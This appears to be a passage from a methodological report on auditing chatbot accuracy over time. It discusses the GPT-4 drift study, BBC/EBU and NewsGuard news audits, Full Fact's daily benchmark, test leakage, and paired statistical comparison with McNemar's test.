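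An auditor can check a correction by asking about the fact in several forms. If a chatbot used to date Culloden to 1745, the auditor can repeat the original question, reword it, ask which battle took place on 16 April 1746, and ask how many years separated Culloden from the rising of 1715 (31). A few questions about other battles will show whether the correction has made related answers worse.

Auditors can also measure how long chatbots take to correct errors without planting false claims, because propagandists and pranksters already spread them. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false stories before and after it published its fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some models gave the right answer a few days later, while others stayed wrong.

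Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. This helps readers, but it also means that a fact-checker's old questions become easier for models over time than questions about new falsehoods.

### An early warning about scoring

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the best-known early attempt to track a model, comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. Although the study used the same questions and scoring both times, its results misled many readers, who took them as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

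Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "not prime" would score zero on such a test, but 100 percent if every number were composite. The June version had mostly switched to answering "not prime". When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, the earlier version scored 84 percent and the June version 51 percent, which is about what a model gets by giving the same answer every time.

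The fall in working programs was largely due to formatting. The June version put marks around its code that a chat window uses to format it, and the scoring program tried to run those marks too. The researchers had not tested whether the code was correct. The change could break software that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program, but it was not evidence that the model had become worse at programming. A reference audit can go wrong in the same way if its grader looks for "1746" alone on the first line and a new version of the model starts with a sentence of explanation.

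### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news before it joined the EBU for the larger study. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second, counting only answers that BBC journalists judged. In the first round, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to each chatbot, as Press Gazette reported, and rated the answers on seven criteria, according to Digital Content Next (2025). Most of this changed in the second round:

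| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| When the chatbots answered | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
| Answers judged | 362 | 237 |
| Criteria | Seven | Five |
| ChatGPT | Enterprise | Free |
| Copilot and Perplexity | Pro | Free |
| Gemini | Standard | Free |
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Significant accuracy issue | 31% | 25% |

The questions were different too. The EBU fixed most of them further ahead because 22 organisations had to agree on them, so fewer were about stories that were still developing when the chatbots answered. Chatbots do badly on such stories, so this change probably improved the score. Switching from paid to free versions probably made it worse.

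The effect of the criteria is less clear. The EBU says it compared only indicators that both rounds measured in similar ways. But the 51 percent matches the first round's headline figure, which also counted answers that failed on impartiality or on how they represented BBC content. If the EBU did not recalculate that figure, the older answers were judged on two more criteria than the newer ones.

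Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall fall. If all the answers were independent, the 14-point difference would be 3.4 standard errors. They were not independent, because four chatbots answered each question and a difficult story can lead all of them to make mistakes. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The fall in accuracy issues from 31 to 25 percent is only 1.6 standard errors even if every answer is independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

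Much of the improvement may have come from correcting one fault. In the first round, 25 answers, mostly from Gemini, had no direct link to a source, but only one did in the second. If all of those answers counted as failures for that reason alone, the drop would account for 6.5 of the 14 points. Gemini also improved on accuracy, with the share of its answers that had significant accuracy issues falling from 46 to 25 percent. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o in both rounds, so its lack of progress is not surprising.

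Judging by this comparison, the chatbots were probably doing better on BBC questions by mid-2025, especially in showing their sources, but nobody can say by how many points. The EBU draws roughly the same conclusion. For Copilot and Perplexity, the broadcasters could not record which model had answered, because the free products did not offer a choice.

Repeating the study takes a lot of time. Journalists said checking a single answer could take several hours. In October 2025 the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

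### NewsGuard's changing falsehoods

NewsGuard audited ten leading chatbots every month from the summer of 2024. It took ten false claims that were circulating at the time and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, as someone who already believed the claim, and as someone who wanted to spread it. It published only the average until August 2025, when it named the chatbots and reported that they had repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

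NewsGuard's headline was that the rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year. Its full results are more mixed:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |

The chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones because they had stopped declining. NewsGuard attributes this to the addition of live web search, which let them answer questions about recent events but also led them to pages that propagandists had planted. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, a much smaller increase than in the headline figure. If a debunking earns 1 point and declining earns none, the 2025 chatbots score higher as long as the penalty for a false answer is less than about 0.8 points. A higher penalty seems right for claims that could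 lead someone to refuse a vaccine.

The false claims were also different each month. This keeps the test current and prevents companies from preparing for it, but one month's claims may be harder to debunk than another's. Each audit collected 300 answers, 30 for each claim. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.2, the 300 would provide about as much information as 44 independent answers, and the rise from 18 to 35 percent would be about 1.8 standard errors. Those two months alone are therefore weak evidence of a trend. The monthly results in between are better evidence, since an unlucky choice of claims would probably not recur month after month.

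The 2026 test with NPR does not belong in the series, because almost everything about it was different. It covered 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and six chatbots instead of ten. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives, up from 65 percent. But NewsGuard asked only two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. It left out requests from users who want to spread the falsehood, which often produce false text.

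NPR also wrote its own scoring rules. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the beginning, analysed the premise or sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR called an answer that met only some of these conditions "muddled" and counted it as a failure. For example, Meta AI affirmed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The chatbots may well have improved between 2025 and 2026, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

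### Asking the same questions every day

For its benchmark, the charity Full Fact instead asks the models the same questions every day, so changes in the results can't come from changes in the questions (*A benchmark for AI to build trust*). Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks. Full Fact found many reliable answers, but some chatbots presented old information as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

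One switch from wrong to right says little about whether the product has changed. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, its answers on two successive days will differ in correctness with a probability of

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32,

or about one time in three, with no change to the model at all. A reader who happened to ask on Sunday still got the wrong answer, so the inconsistency is worth reporting. It just isn't a sign of improvement.

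Ten weeks of daily answers can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a chatbot is right on 35 of the 70 days. If its answers vary at random from day to day, it will switch between right and wrong about 35 times. If it was wrong until the company changed something and right from then on, it will switch once, and auditors can look for a new version or a new page in the search results around that date.

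Full Fact's design is very good for finding out when an answer changed, but poor for estimating how often a chatbot is right in general, because it has only 22 questions. Even with the questions asked every day, a score of 80 percent could still have a margin of error of about 17 points.

### When the questions leak

Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers. This lets anyone check its judgements, which is important for a charity that asks companies to be open. It also means that a chatbot may find the answers online when somebody asks the same question again.

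Test answers sometimes leak to models through web search. In 2025 Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, examined what models with web search read while taking well-known tests. For about 3 percent of the questions, the models had found a copy of the test with its answers. When the researchers blocked the site that hosted the copies, the models' accuracy on those questions fell.

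Leaks through training are harder to detect because outsiders can't search the training texts. The usual check is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and compare the scores. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. A lower score on new questions is evidence of a leak only if those questions are no harder, so the researchers tried to match the two sets by how many people could solve the problems and how many steps the solutions took.

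Asking a chatbot a secret question sends the question to the company that runs the chatbot. The auditor should turn off any setting that lets the company train on the conversation, and should never include the answer key. Grading answers with a model on the company's service would send it both the question and the correct answer, so a model that runs on the auditor's computer is safer for grading secret questions.

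### A design that separates the causes

An auditor who plans to repeat an audit can keep some of the questions secret and use them unchanged in every round. The rest are written fresh each time to the same specification and published after use so that others can check them. To prove that the secret questions have not changed, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, a short code that would be different if anyone altered a single character.

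Every answer in the key needs a source and the date someone last checked it. The auditor rechecks every answer before each round. If the correct answer has changed, as with the Pope, the auditor should move the question from the comparison between rounds to a separate group used to measure how quickly the audited source catches up. It is also worth copying the broadcasters, who marked each answer with its date and told the journalists reviewing it to judge it by the facts on that day.

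For each answer, the auditor records the model version, the settings and the exact wording of the question. If the company still offers the old version through the developer interface, the auditor reruns it in the new round. However, companies withdraw old versions, and when they replace the one in the app, users usually can't switch back. A model with downloadable weights is a useful control because the auditor can keep it unchanged for years. With search off, its score should change only by chance unless the answer key or the grading has changed.

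Reviewers can become stricter between rounds without noticing. To detect this, the auditor mixes some saved answers from the previous round with the new ones, hides the dates and has the new reviewers judge both. A machine grader needs the same check whenever its own model version changes.

The results then help to identify the cause of a change:

| Cause | New version on the core | Old version, rerun on the core | New version against old on fresh questions |
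|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | Higher | About the same | Better |
| The facts changed but the key was updated | Often lower | Often lower too | No consistent difference |
| The core leaked | Higher | About the same | No better |
| Chance | Slightly higher or lower | Slightly higher or lower | No consistent difference |

A leak through search is an exception, because an old version with search on can also find the leaked answers. Comparing both versions with search off helps rule out such a leak.

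Rerunning the old version also shows whether the fresh questions have become harder. Suppose the old version scored 80 percent on the first round's fresh questions but scores only 72 percent on the second round's. The second round's questions are harder, so a new version that scores 76 percent on them is four points better than the old one, even though its score is lower than the old version's first-round score.

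### The paired test

The core has another advantage, which is that the auditor can compare the two rounds question by question. In the example that began with 340 and then 354 correct answers out of 400, the details might be these:

| | Right in round two | Wrong in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in round one | 330 | 10 | 340 |
| Wrong in round one | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 354 | 46 | 400 |

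The 366 questions with the same result both times say nothing about the direction of change. Of the other 34, 24 improved and 10 got worse. If the chatbot had not changed, each of these 34 would have been equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two groups would have a standard deviation of √34, or about 5.8. The observed difference is 14, so

z = (24 − 10)/√(24 + 10) = 14/√34 ≈ 2.4.

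A difference this large would occur by chance about two times in a hundred. This calculation uses McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

An auditor who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples:

z = (0.885 − 0.85)/√(0.85 × 0.15/400 + 0.885 × 0.115/400) ≈ 1.5.

A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the auditor would report no clear change. This calculation uses the same data but allows for the possibility that one round had easier questions, which can't happen when the questions are identical.

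The paired comparison gives an estimated improvement of about 0.7 to 6.3 points. Detecting smaller changes takes far more questions. If about 8.5 percent of results change between rounds, as they did here, an auditor needs roughly 1,700 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point improvement.

The test also can't show whether the model improved or the questions leaked, since either would make more answers improve than get worse. Auditors still need the fresh questions and the old version to distinguish the two. Monthly testing will also sometimes produce false alarms. Over eleven month-to-month comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, a source that never changed would have roughly a four in ten chance of at least one "significant" rise or fall. Before announcing a change, the auditor should ask the core questions again and check whether the difference remains.
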